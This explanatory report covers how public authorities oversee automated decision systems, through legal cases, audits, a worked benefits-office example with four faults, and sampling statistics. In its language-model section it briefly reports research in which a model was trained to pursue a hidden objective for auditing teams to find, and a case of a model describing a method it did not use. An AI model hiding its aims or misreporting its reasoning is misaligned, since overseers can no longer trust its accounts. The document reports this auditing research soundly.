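# Human oversight of automated decisions in government: who does it and what they examine

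## Automated decisions in government and the people responsible for them

Public authorities in many countries use software to decide who receives a benefit, how much tax a household owes, whose driving licence to suspend and which applications to check for fraud. Sometimes an official reads the software's output and then decides for themselves, but sometimes nobody checks it. Many laws require human oversight of such software, which raises the practical questions of what the overseer should examine and who the overseer should be. The overseer could examine how the system works or the results it produces, and could be an administrator (a public official without a technical role) or one of the technical staff who build, test and maintain the software.

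### What an automated decision system is

An administrative decision is a legally binding ruling on what is lawful for one person or firm in one case. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) gives the examples of granting childcare benefits and refusing permission to build a house. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision, or that produces a score, flag or recommendation on which an official bases one. Such systems predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Roehl reviews a 2002 account of the Netherlands, where software already handled minor traffic offences and student grants and loans from start to finish.

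In a rule-based system, people write every rule in advance, usually in if-then form, such as "if the claimant is over 18 and earns less than a set amount, pay the allowance." To build a machine-learned model, technical staff instead feed a large set of past cases to a program, which derives from them a rule for turning inputs into outputs, such as a set of weights that add up to a fraud score. The legal scholar Oriol Mir, in a chapter of Hofmann and Pflücke's *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), argues that an authority can give reasons for its decision more easily when the code repeats the legal rules than when the rule was derived from data, and that with some models even the programmers often cannot explain a result.

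Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that hand-written rules are not always easier to understand than learned models, because thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to keep in mind, while experts can read some learned models fairly well. One readable model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a family its own weight, and an auditor can look up the weights. An auditor would learn little from reading the weights of a deep neural network. The typology also includes two newer kinds of system. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are usually trained by an outside company, and agents carry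 out a series of steps on their own.

The software's role in a decision also varies. It may only collect data and display it to an official, propose a decision that the official can correct, or decide without an official. The second arrangement is awkward because an official who signs whatever the software proposes adds very little. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the European Union's own institutions, recommends that authorities treat a system as if it operated alone when officials rely heavily on its recommendations.

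Governments differ on what they count as automated decision-making. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that merely summarises a file for an officer, matches data from several sources or estimates the probability of fraud. It covers simple rule-based systems as well as AI. It excludes software that only applies clear statutory criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, or that calculates costs from published formulas.

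That exclusion makes sense if the danger lies in replacing human judgment, but someone must first judge whether a criterion is clear. Paul Miller, who investigates complaints against public agencies as Ombudsman of the Australian state of New South Wales, is sceptical about how often criteria are clear. He writes in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’* that rules that look black and white can have a nuanced scope, and he expects mistakes in turning law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in government automation. If he is right, simple automated calculations need at least as much oversight as more sophisticated software.

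### One claim, from statute to payment

A fictional benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year for a low-income allowance. A rule-based system calculates what each claimant should get. A machine-learned model then gives each claim a fraud score and flags about 5,000 a year for a fraud check. The system grants or refuses the other 95,000 without any official seeing them.

The legislator and a responsible manager make decisions that affect a claim for an allowance before it arrives. The legislator enacts a statute that sets who may receive the allowance and how the office must count income. The responsible manager, the official who answers for the programme and the system it uses, decides to automate the work, describes what the software should do and signs a contract for part of it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call this stage commissioning. They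 want authorities to keep records of it, including the system's purpose, the impact assessment and the tender documents, because problems with a decision often originate outside the model, in the choice of what to use it for or in an untested assumption.

Technical staff then do two different jobs. For the entitlement rules, they turn the statute into code, and Miller would have lawyers, policymakers and operational experts on the same team. For the fraud model, they choose the training data, here the files of past claims in which investigators did or did not find fraud, then train and test the model. The model flags claims that score above a threshold, a single number in a settings file that determines how many people face a check. In this office, a contractor's data scientist picked the threshold and the responsible manager approved it, so the people who design the system now largely make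 a choice that case officers used to make claim by claim.

A claimant fills in an online form. The system fetches her earnings from the tax authority, applies the rules and calculates a payment amount and a fraud score. If the score is low, the system issues the decision and pays her. If it is high, the payment waits and the claim goes to a case officer, the official who handles individual cases. The case officer can ask for payslips, clear the claim or refuse it. The same office therefore uses full automation for most claimants and decision support for the flagged ones. The difference matters to claimants. Mir similarly argues that, as a matter of procedure, using an algorithm to pick out possible frauds for investigation is a lighter step than using one to revoke a benefit.

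The software still has no legal standing. Miller explains that, under Australian law, parliament confers a statutory power on a legal person, never on a thing. The power to grant the allowance stays with the official or body named in the statute, and if the statute gives them a discretion, they must actually exercise it.

After the decision, the claimant may appeal, an auditor may inspect the programme, and a court may review a single decision or the whole arrangement. Cobbe and colleagues treat each of these as a forum to which somebody inside the process is accountable. They stress that the forums need different information, because what helps a claimant may be useless to a court. English courts, whose approach they build on, mostly consider whether the process was lawful rather than whether the result was right.

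A ruling of that kind can still affect an entire system. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting for the Social Relief of Distress grant, launched in 2020, unconstitutional and invalid. A think tank and a civil society movement brought the case, and the government has appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal.

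### Oversight, appeal and audit

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The operator must have proper training and enough authority to override the system's output. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so under the EDPS's definition its members were observers rather than operators, however well they understood the method.

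The EDPS took its definition from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. The power to change things can be modest. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the system's provider.

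Sterz and colleagues also hold that engineering decisions and performance monitoring are not themselves oversight, even when the overseer does both. This is hard to reconcile with their view that an overseer can exert influence by adjusting a system's parameters, and with the EDPS's definition, which puts monitoring first. Suppose a data scientist at the benefits office raises the fraud threshold because the model flags too many honest people. She has reduced a risk to claimants by changing a setting, which looks like both oversight and engineering. A definition that forces a choice between the two could exclude technical staff from oversight without anyone checking whether they are good at it.

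Timing is another difficulty. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, when an official can still stop an output before it takes effect, but no official is involved at that point in 95,000 of the office's claims. For such volumes, the EDPS discusses sampling, in which officials review a representative subset of outputs afterwards. Sampling is practical, but it comes too late for anyone the system has already harmed, and an error in a claim outside the sample may go unnoticed.

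An office must oversee its own automated decisions whether or not anybody complains. An appeal, by contrast, starts only when a claimant suspects that something is wrong and is willing to contest it, and it normally concerns that claimant's case alone. External audits are done by a body outside the office. The EDPS wants them to cover the overseers as well as the software, for example by measuring how far the overseers accept its outputs uncritically.

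Overseers can do that job in two broad ways. System examination means checking the rules, data, model, settings and code that produce the outputs, for example by comparing the age limit in the code with the relevant section of the statute. Output review means checking what the system produced, in a single case or across many, for example by reading one refusal letter or counting last month's refusals.

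The EDPS quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, in which she argued that a human operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Her argument assumes the check happens in real time, so it may not fully apply to a benefits office, where staff can set aside a week to read the rules.

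### Four faults in the benefits office

Suppose that the office's system has four faults.

Fault A is a rule that misstates the statute. The statute requires the office to average a claimant's earnings over three months, but the code uses only the latest month for every claim. People with steady wages still get the right amount, while people with irregular work get too much or too little. Such mistakes have a long record. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, which typically failed because rules were wrongly coded or the software distorted policy. Miller explains that these errors can last because they may not be obvious to any particular person they affect, and an authority that suspects one may struggle to find its source.

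Fault B affects a single claimant, who shares a name and date of birth with another woman. The system attaches the other woman's earnings to her claim, applies the income limit and refuses her.

Fault C is in the fraud model, which wrongly flags one group more often than others. It flags 10 of every 100 honest claimants born abroad and 2 of every 100 born in the country. The people it flags wait for their money while a case officer asks for papers. No one at the office intended this gap or wrote a rule to create it, but hand-written rules can create a similar one. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may disadvantage women on maternity leave.

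In Fault D, the system applies a rule correctly, but the result is harsh. The statute counts the income of every adult at the address. One claimant has taken in her dying brother, and his pension puts the household over the income limit even though all of it is spent on his care. It is debatable whether this is a fault of the system, since the code applies exactly what the legislature enacted.

In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the responsible department had administered its aged-care assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors cannot override the result of a digital tool, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

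Who at the benefits office would notice each of the four depends on what each person sees. A case officer sees only the claims that the model has flagged, one at a time. A developer sees the code but may never have read the statute. The responsible manager gets monthly totals, and the claimant gets a letter.

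## How to examine a system's rules, data, model and code

Fault A, the misstated earnings rule, can go unnoticed at the benefits office because the developer knows only the code and a lawyer in the same building knows only the statute. A large part of examining a system is having one person read both. This is straightforward for written rules, harder for a machine-learned model, which has no statute to match, and harder still for a language model.

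### Rule-based systems

The examiner starts by listing every rule the software applies, using the specification, the settings files and the code, and writes the legal provision behind each rule next to it. This shows which rules misstate the law or have no basis in it. The examiner then goes through the statute and looks for the rule that carries out each provision, to find requirements that nobody programmed.

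Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public bodies, reported a rule without a legal basis in BOSCO, the program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills in Spain. It told Spain's Supreme Court that BOSCO required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not mention (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025*, 2025).

Reading is not enough, because people misread code and because rules that are correct separately can go wrong together. So the examiner also invents claimants, works out from the statute what each should get, and only then runs them through the software. Suppose that the allowance has an income limit of 1,000 a month:

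| Invented claimant | Earnings, last three months | Three-month average (statute) | Latest month (code) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 900, 900, 900 | 900 | 900 | Correctly granted |
| Irregular work, rising | 300, 600, 1,800 | 900 | 1,800 | Wrongly refused |
| Irregular work, falling | 1,800, 1,200, 300 | 1,100 | 300 | Wrongly granted |

A test with a thousand steady earners would produce no errors, because Fault A appears only when someone's income varies. The examiner has to think of including such a person. It also matters who works out the expected answers, because a developer who has misread the statute will expect the 1,800 to count, and the test will pass despite the mistake.

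Examiners can't invent a test case for every combination of conditions, since just twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million combinations. They concentrate instead on cases at a limit (a claimant who earns exactly 1,000 where that is the income limit), on exceptions, and on cases where two rules interact.

ASOCEX, the association of Spain's regional public auditors, approved a similar procedure in December 2025 in its *GPF-OCEX 5375 Guía de auditoría de determinados procesos automatizados*. The guide advises auditors to test inputs against outputs, preferably in a separate test environment, and to follow one operation through the system from start to finish. It also calls for a dated record of every change to the code. A clean result for last year's version is of little use if somebody has since edited the income rule. ASOCEX notes that auditors can now recompute every result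 of simple calculations such as payroll.

### Machine-learned models

The examiner of the fraud model has to find out whether the training data were suitable, whether the input variables are acceptable, what effect the threshold has and who is harmed by the model's mistakes. They can't trace the model's weights to the law, because no section of the statute sets how many points a claimant should get for having moved house twice.

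The training data come from past investigations, and investigators only find fraud where they look. If they used to look mainly at claimants born abroad, the files will contain more proven fraud by those claimants even if everyone cheats equally often. The model will then reproduce that pattern. The examiner can't detect this from the model alone and has to find out how earlier investigators picked their cases.

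The list of input variables can also mislead. Technical staff may have left out country of birth, but a postcode or a short work history can stand in for it. An examiner can check for this by trying to predict the missing variable from the remaining ones. If the predictions are fairly accurate, the model can use those variables as a substitute for the missing one.

The examiner calculates how many claimants the office would have checked at other thresholds, how many frauds it would have caught and how many honest people would have waited for their money. The responsible manager needs those figures to understand the threshold's effects before approving it.

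The next check compares error rates by group. Suppose that 98,000 of the year's 100,000 claims are honest, 18,000 of them from people born abroad and 80,000 from people born in the country. At the rates in Fault C (10% and 2%), the model wrongly flags 1,800 people born abroad and 1,600 born in the country. People born abroad make 18% of the honest claims but receive 53% of the false alarms.

The office can't calculate these rates from its files alone. It knows which flagged claimants turned out to be honest, but nobody has investigated the 95,000 that the model did not flag, so the office has to estimate how many of those are honest, for instance by investigating a random sample. Measuring error rates also means looking at outputs, so system examination is hard to separate from output review here. A reasonable distinction is that the examiner of a system runs the model on test cases with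 known answers, separately from live decisions.

### Language models

Suppose the office adds a language model that summarises claimants' letters for case officers. Its weights are as unreadable as those of any deep neural network, but the summaries also depend on things the office controls, which the examiner can read.

The software sends the model the same written instructions with every letter. If they ask for a summary of income and household members only, the summary for a woman who has taken in her dying brother will list two adults and a pension but leave out his illness. The software may also fetch guidance documents for the model, and if these still include last year's income limit, some summaries will cite it. The settings determine which version of the model the office uses, how much randomness it allows, and which databases the software can reach. Suppliers replace versions, so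 the examiner should record which one they tested and repeat the tests after a change.

The same letter can produce different summaries, so one successful test proves little. The examiner runs each test letter many times and counts the failures. The examiner then changes one detail, such as the claimant's name, and runs the letter again.

The ASOCEX guide excludes AI with non-deterministic results, meaning systems that can give different outputs for the same input. It classifies machine learning in general as non-deterministic, which is questionable, because a fraud model with fixed weights gives the same claim the same score every time. Such a model is harder to audit than a payroll program because there is no legal text to check the weights against, but much of the guide would still apply to it, including the parts on versions, logs and access rights.

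Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers by examining its internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced which internal features of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to particular answers. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the sum and others worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. An office that asks a model to justify a summary may similarly get a plausible account of steps the model never took. The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

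There is some evidence that access to a model's weights and training data helps people examine it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. Because the training data also helped, the teams' success can't be attributed to the weights alone. A public authority that rents a model from a supplier usually has no more access than the fourth team had.

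In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. This would be more convenient for an auditor, but the answers can be wrong, so the auditor has to check them too. These methods can produce useful leads about a particular behaviour, but none of them produces a complete list of rules, which an examiner of a rule-based system takes for granted.

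### The argument from repetition

All this is expensive, and an authority might prefer to have officials check decisions as they come out. The main argument against relying on that runs as follows:

1. Software applies the same rule to every case, so a mistake in the rule recurs wherever the rule applies.
2. A person who reviews one case sees one result, which may look reasonable, and does not see the others.
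3. Correcting that result leaves the rule as it was.
4. Therefore somebody has to examine the rule.

A Spanish government centre has processed more than 20 million speeding reports automatically, according to *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente* (Cerrillo Martínez, 2026).

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the standard example. From 2015 the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the recipient did not explain the difference, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A woman might, for instance, earn A$26,000 in six months, lose her job, and truthfully report no income during the next six months on benefits. The system would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculate a debt as if she had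 concealed that amount in every fortnight on benefits. The law based her entitlement on what she earned in each fortnight. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people.

Robodebt supports the argument's claim about repetition, but the claim about reviewers of single cases needs correcting. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. He could see this from one file because he compared the method with the statute instead of checking the arithmetic. But he had no power to change the rule for people whose cases he did not hear. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government kept using averages until late 2019.

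Reading the code would not have helped much either. Averaging was part of the proposal from the start, and the programmers had built what the government wanted, so an examiner who compared the code with the specification would have found nothing wrong. The examiner needed to compare the specification with the statute, which required no programming. A lawyer in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, according to the royal commission's 2023 report on the scheme.

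*Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020) concerned a live facial recognition model that the police used to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use in court. An officer checked each match before the police approached anyone, and the lower court treated this as a safeguard against discrimination, but the Court of Appeal of England and Wales disagreed. British equality law requires public authorities to consider in advance whether their policies may discriminate, so the police had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. They could not learn this by checking single matches, and the judges added that people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

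The police had some statistics on matches, but the system almost immediately deleted the faces of people who did not match, so the police did not know who had walked past the cameras. The benefits office has the same difficulty with its 95,000 unflagged claims.

The court did not find that the software was biased, and it did not tell the police to read the code. Independent tests on a suitable set of faces might have satisfied the court. The ruling therefore supports examining the system as a whole, but gives less guidance on how closely to examine its internal workings.

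The argument shows that reviewing single cases is not enough, but it does not by itself prove that anyone must examine the rule. Somebody who studies thousands of results together may notice a pattern without opening the system. The need to examine the rule also depends on two practical points. Before launch there are no live results to study, and after launch a pattern may show that something is wrong without showing which line to change.

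### What courts require authorities to know and disclose

An authority can't explain a system it doesn't understand, and several courts have attached legal consequences to this. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, which reviewed a law on fully automated administrative decisions, France's Constitutional Council held that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. It concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Under that test, a fraud model that technical staff train once and then freeze might be acceptable, but one that keeps adjusting its weights by itself would not be.

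The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on the case of teachers whom an algorithm had sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it held that the people affected must be able to learn who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it sets priorities and which data it uses. The authority must also translate the technical formula back into a legal rule, the reverse of the first step described above, so that citizens can understand it and a judge can review it.

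In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people in that position to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court suggested that it might help to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The same rule applies to public authorities, so a benefits office that sent a refused claimant only its source code would probably not comply.

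Spain's Supreme Court did order the release of source code for a program called BOSCO, but to a foundation, Civio, rather than to an individual claimant. Electricity companies enter an applicant's details into BOSCO and have to follow the green or red flag it returns. Refused applicants are normally given no reasons. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, more than half a million applications had failed, some of them because of BOSCO. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) says the foundation received dozens of calls from people the program had wrongly turned down, and then asked the ministry for documents and the code. The documents showed that BOSCO was refusing eligible people, but the ministry did not release the code.

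Two lower courts sided with the ministry. The second, the Audiencia Nacional, reasoned that the program was only a tool and that courts could judge the legality of each decision without examining it. This was in effect an argument for relying on output review. The Tribunal Supremo overturned that judgment in September 2025. It held that the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters the programmers chose, and that a functional description does not let anyone check precisely whether the instructions match the regulations. It also pointed out that automation multiplies errors, and that Spain had no independent authority to make sure such programs worked correctly.

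The case is weaker evidence for reading code than the outcome suggests, because Civio found the known errors through phone calls and documents that didn't include the code. Reading the code could reveal what those documents left out, and Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* accordingly presents the ruling as a way to determine whether there are further errors.

### Objections to examining systems from the inside

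Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that access to source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A program's behaviour depends on the data it receives and the environment it runs in, and no general method can predict everything a program will do from its code alone. Readers also can't be sure that the code they were given is the code that made the decision. In the US green card lottery, one of the paper's examples, someone who reads the program can't confirm that a particular draw was fair, because the result depends on random numbers generated when the program runs.

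They propose that authorities design systems so that others can verify them. Before making any decisions, the authority publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which works like a sealed envelope. Later it can give a claimant a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the rule produced their result but keeps the rule secret. This would show whether the office applied the same rule to everyone. Somebody would still have to compare the rule with the statute to check that it is lawful, because the office could use the same method to prove that it had applied Fault A to all claimants alike. So the objection is right about code on its own, and it is a good reason to run tests, keep logs and identify the version in use.

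Suppliers often object that their models are trade secrets. In *Bridges*, the manufacturer refused to disclose its training data. The Court of Appeal found the refusal understandable but held that it did not release the police from their duty. The Italian Council of State held in judgment 8472 of December 2019 that companies supplying tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU court required the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The French Constitutional Council allows trade secrets to be kept but forbids fully automated decisions if the authority can't communicate the algorithm's main features without revealing those secrets.

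These rulings make it hard for an authority to use ignorance of its own system as an excuse. In practice, access depends mostly on the contract, because an office that did not secure access when it bought the software is in a weak position to negotiate it later. ASOCEX tells auditors to ask whether the authority holds the source code or has a contract that guarantees access to it.

Publishing how a system works can help people game it. If claimants learn that the fraud model reacts to a change of bank account shortly before a claim, dishonest ones will keep their old account. This is a real problem for fraud detection but a minor one for entitlement rules, which the statute already makes public. Gaming is an objection to publication, but an internal examiner or an auditor can still read the fraud model without telling anyone which variables it uses.

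The Spanish government also raised a security concern. BOSCO connects to tax and social security records and handles data on disability and gender-based violence, and the national cryptology centre warned that releasing any program's source code makes its weaknesses more serious. The Tribunal Supremo replied that if a risk common to all software justified refusal, every request for code would fail, and that outside scrutiny can also help the authority find and fix weaknesses early. This is a fair reply to a general warning, but it would be less persuasive against evidence of a specific vulnerability. To protect the state's copyright, the court suggested conditions such as a confidentiality undertaking, which would also reduce the security risk.

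The hardest objection to answer is that some models are opaque. With a deep neural network, an examiner can have full access and still not understand why one claimant scored 0.8 and another 0.3. The examiner can check the data, the threshold and the error rates, and can recommend a simpler model if it performs nearly as well. Examining the system can go no further than that, so the authority has to either rely on what it can learn from the outputs or avoid using the model for decisions it must be able to explain.

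### What public auditors found

Public auditors have examined real systems in this way, and much of what they found concerned the organisation around the software. The ASOCEX guide reproduces a February 2025 audit in which Andalusia's audit chamber examined a software robot that had checked pandemic grants for hotels. The robot's design guide set out 40 checks. By the time of the audit, the robot was no longer running and the original evidence of some checks was missing, so the auditors used a file with copies of some results. They found that the robot had failed to read some PDFs properly, so staff had to do those checks by hand. The grant system did not reliably record whether a robot or a person had done each check.

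That last defect makes it hard to assign responsibility later. Without knowing who approved a hotel's tax status, nobody can tell whether the robot needs repair or an official needs training. ASOCEX therefore recommends that systems keep unalterable records of each automated decision and the data behind it, and that financial or compliance auditors work in mixed teams with IT auditors.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the central government, published a framework for auditing algorithms in January 2021. It covers governance, data and model, privacy, and general IT controls such as who can change the software, and includes ethical questions in each area. In May 2022 the court reported on nine algorithms, some simple and some complex. Three met the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over how the algorithm performed, bias, and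 unauthorised access. The police, for example, did not check for bias in an algorithm that predicted where and when incidents were likely.

The Dutch figures suggest that many authorities had not carried out examinations they could easily have done. They don't measure how many decisions were wrong, because an unmet requirement is a risk and doesn't prove that anyone was harmed.

Spanish law gives the state comptroller's office more power than auditors usually have. ASOCEX explains that the office must audit the state's automated financial procedures before the government approves the rules governing them. If a later audit finds serious defects and the authority does not fix them in time, the comptroller general suspends the program, whereas Robodebt's critics inside government had no comparable power.

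### Which of the four faults it finds

System examination works best on Fault A. An examiner who compares the income rule with the statute will see the discrepancy, and testing the system with an invented claimant who has irregular earnings will confirm it.

It can also find Fault C if the examiner measures error rates by group and has the data to do so. An examiner who only reads the list of variables could easily miss the fault, particularly if country of birth is not on the list.

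This kind of examination mostly misses Fault B. The income rule is correct and the code applies it correctly, but to another woman's earnings. A careful examiner might test the system with two invented claimants who share a name and date of birth, and discover that it can't tell them apart. That would expose the weakness in the matching rule but would not identify the real claimant whom the office has already refused.

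In Fault D the system would pass the examination, because its code matches the statute. Even if the examiner tests it with an invented claimant whose brother is dying, the software refuses, which is the expected answer under the statute.

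## How to examine outputs, singly and in bulk

The decision to refuse the woman who took in her dying brother passes every test of the software, but an official who reads her file may still object to it. Output review depends on judging results this way.

People can examine a system's outputs in three ways. An official can check a decision before it takes effect. Officials can draw a random sample of cases and decide them again without seeing the system's answers. An analyst can monitor aggregate figures, such as the monthly refusal rate for each group of claimants. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary on the EU AI Act from In Principle, describes a similar range, from a person who takes part in every decision to one who controls only how the system operates in aggregate. In its example of aggregate control, software decides on pay rises, and the overseer makes sure that the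 results stay within a set level of parity without looking at individual rises.

### The case for judging results

The main reason to look at outputs is that they are what affects people, and correct rules can still produce a wrong refusal, as in Fault B.

Output review also requires no programming. A case officer who knows the statute can work out whether a payment is right. *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book on AI and democracy from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, argues that democratic participation should never depend on technical expertise, and that even experts can't scrutinise an algorithm by reading millions of lines of code. The book proposes an independent auditing function, but the same concern is a reason to use methods that a trained administrator can apply.

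Reviewers can also examine the outputs of systems whose workings they can't read, such as a deep neural network or a model that a supplier keeps secret. They need only the cases, the system's answers and some way of establishing the right answers.

But establishing the right answers can be hard and requires knowledge of the law and the facts. A correct result can also come from a bad method. A system that refused everyone on one street would make no mistakes in a year when everyone there happened to earn too much to qualify. Karim Jebari, who contributed a chapter to *Algorithmic Rule*, makes the related point about fairness that we would not accept a coin toss in place of a trial even if it gave the same verdict.

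### Checking a decision before it takes effect

In this method, the software proposes a decision, and an official reads it with the case file and confirms or changes it. Of the three methods, only this one reliably takes place before a mistake can harm the claimant.

Checking every claim is expensive, but perhaps less so than authorities assume. At ten minutes each, 100,000 claims take about 16,700 hours, or the work of about ten full-time officials for a year. Ten minutes is long enough to compare payslips with the recorded earnings, but probably not to ring an employer. The office could instead check only refusals. If the system refuses 12,000 claims a year, that takes 2,000 hours. This is a sensible way to save money because wrong refusals do the most immediate harm, but it misses overpayments that claimants may later have to repay.

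Officials tend to accept what the software proposes (automation bias), and even an alert official who reads one claim at a time may miss a pattern across claims. Both problems are reasons to add the other two methods.

### Deciding a random sample again

Someone at the office draws 300 claims at random from the year's 100,000 and removes the system's decision and fraud score from each file. Experienced case officers then decide the claims using the statute and the original documents. Where their decision differs from the system's, a lawyer or senior official determines which is correct, because case officers are sometimes wrong.

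For the second decision to be independent, case officers need the statute itself and facts from the claimant or her employer, as well as having the system's answer hidden from them. If the file contains only the earnings that the system fetched, an officer will apply the income limit to the wrong woman's earnings and agree with the refusal in Fault B. An officer who works from a manual that mentions only the latest month's earnings will repeat Fault A.

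It also helps to have two officers decide each case separately. If they disagree with each other in 4% of cases, a 5% rate of disagreement with the software is weak evidence against it.

A larger sample is more likely to include a wrong decision. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* decisions in a random sample are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

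| Cases in the sample | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong (1,000 a year) | Chance if 0.1% are wrong (100 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A clean sample of 300 is thus good evidence that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, but not that hardly any are. An office with 100 wrong decisions a year would still get a clean sample about three times out of four. Dividing 3 by the number of cases in a clean sample gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible.

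A sample that does contain errors also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Three mistakes in 300 cases give an estimate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 200 to 2,900 wrong decisions a year at this office.

The formula assumes that the officers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one error in 300 cases, when 1% of decisions are wrong, falls from 95% to 78%. The sample can also miss errors that affect small groups. A group that makes 1% of all claims will contribute about three cases, and even if the system gets 10% of that group's claims wrong, all three will probably be correct. The office has to draw a separate, larger sample from any group it is worried about.

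For a large office, the number of cases sampled matters far more than the percentage. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. That would be 10,000 cases at the benefits office, but only 20 at an office that makes 200 decisions a year.

### The claims that nobody flagged

Many offices review only the cases that their software picks out. Suppose that in another year 1,000 of the benefits office's 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the fraud model flags 5,000 claims, of which 600 are fraudulent:

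| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 94,600 | 95,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Case officers who investigate every flagged claim will find the 600 frauds and the 4,400 false alarms. They will learn that 88% of the flags were wrong and may reasonably ask for a higher threshold. But they won't see the 400 frauds that the model missed, so they can't tell whether it catches 60% of fraud or 95%.

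If technical staff train the next model on these investigations, it will probably overlook the same kinds of fraud.

The office can learn how well the model works only by sampling the other 95,000 claims, and the sample has to be fairly big because missed frauds are rare. The office would need to investigate about 710 unflagged claims for a 95% chance of finding one. If it investigated 2,000 and found eight frauds, it could estimate that the model misses between 160 and 750 a year. That range is wide, and most of the 2,000 people would have sent in their papers for nothing, but a random draw at least spreads the burden evenly across claimants.

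Appeals have a similar bias. People may appeal a refusal, but they rarely appeal an overpayment. An office that learns about mistakes mainly from appeals will hear about the wrongful refusals in Fault A but little about the wrongful grants.

### Germany's duty to examine random tax cases

German law requires tax authorities that use automated risk management to carry out random checks. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* reports that a law in force since January 2017 covers fully automated tax procedures, and that officials must manually check the cases that the software identifies as risky. Low-risk cases may be processed without an official's involvement, according to Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025).

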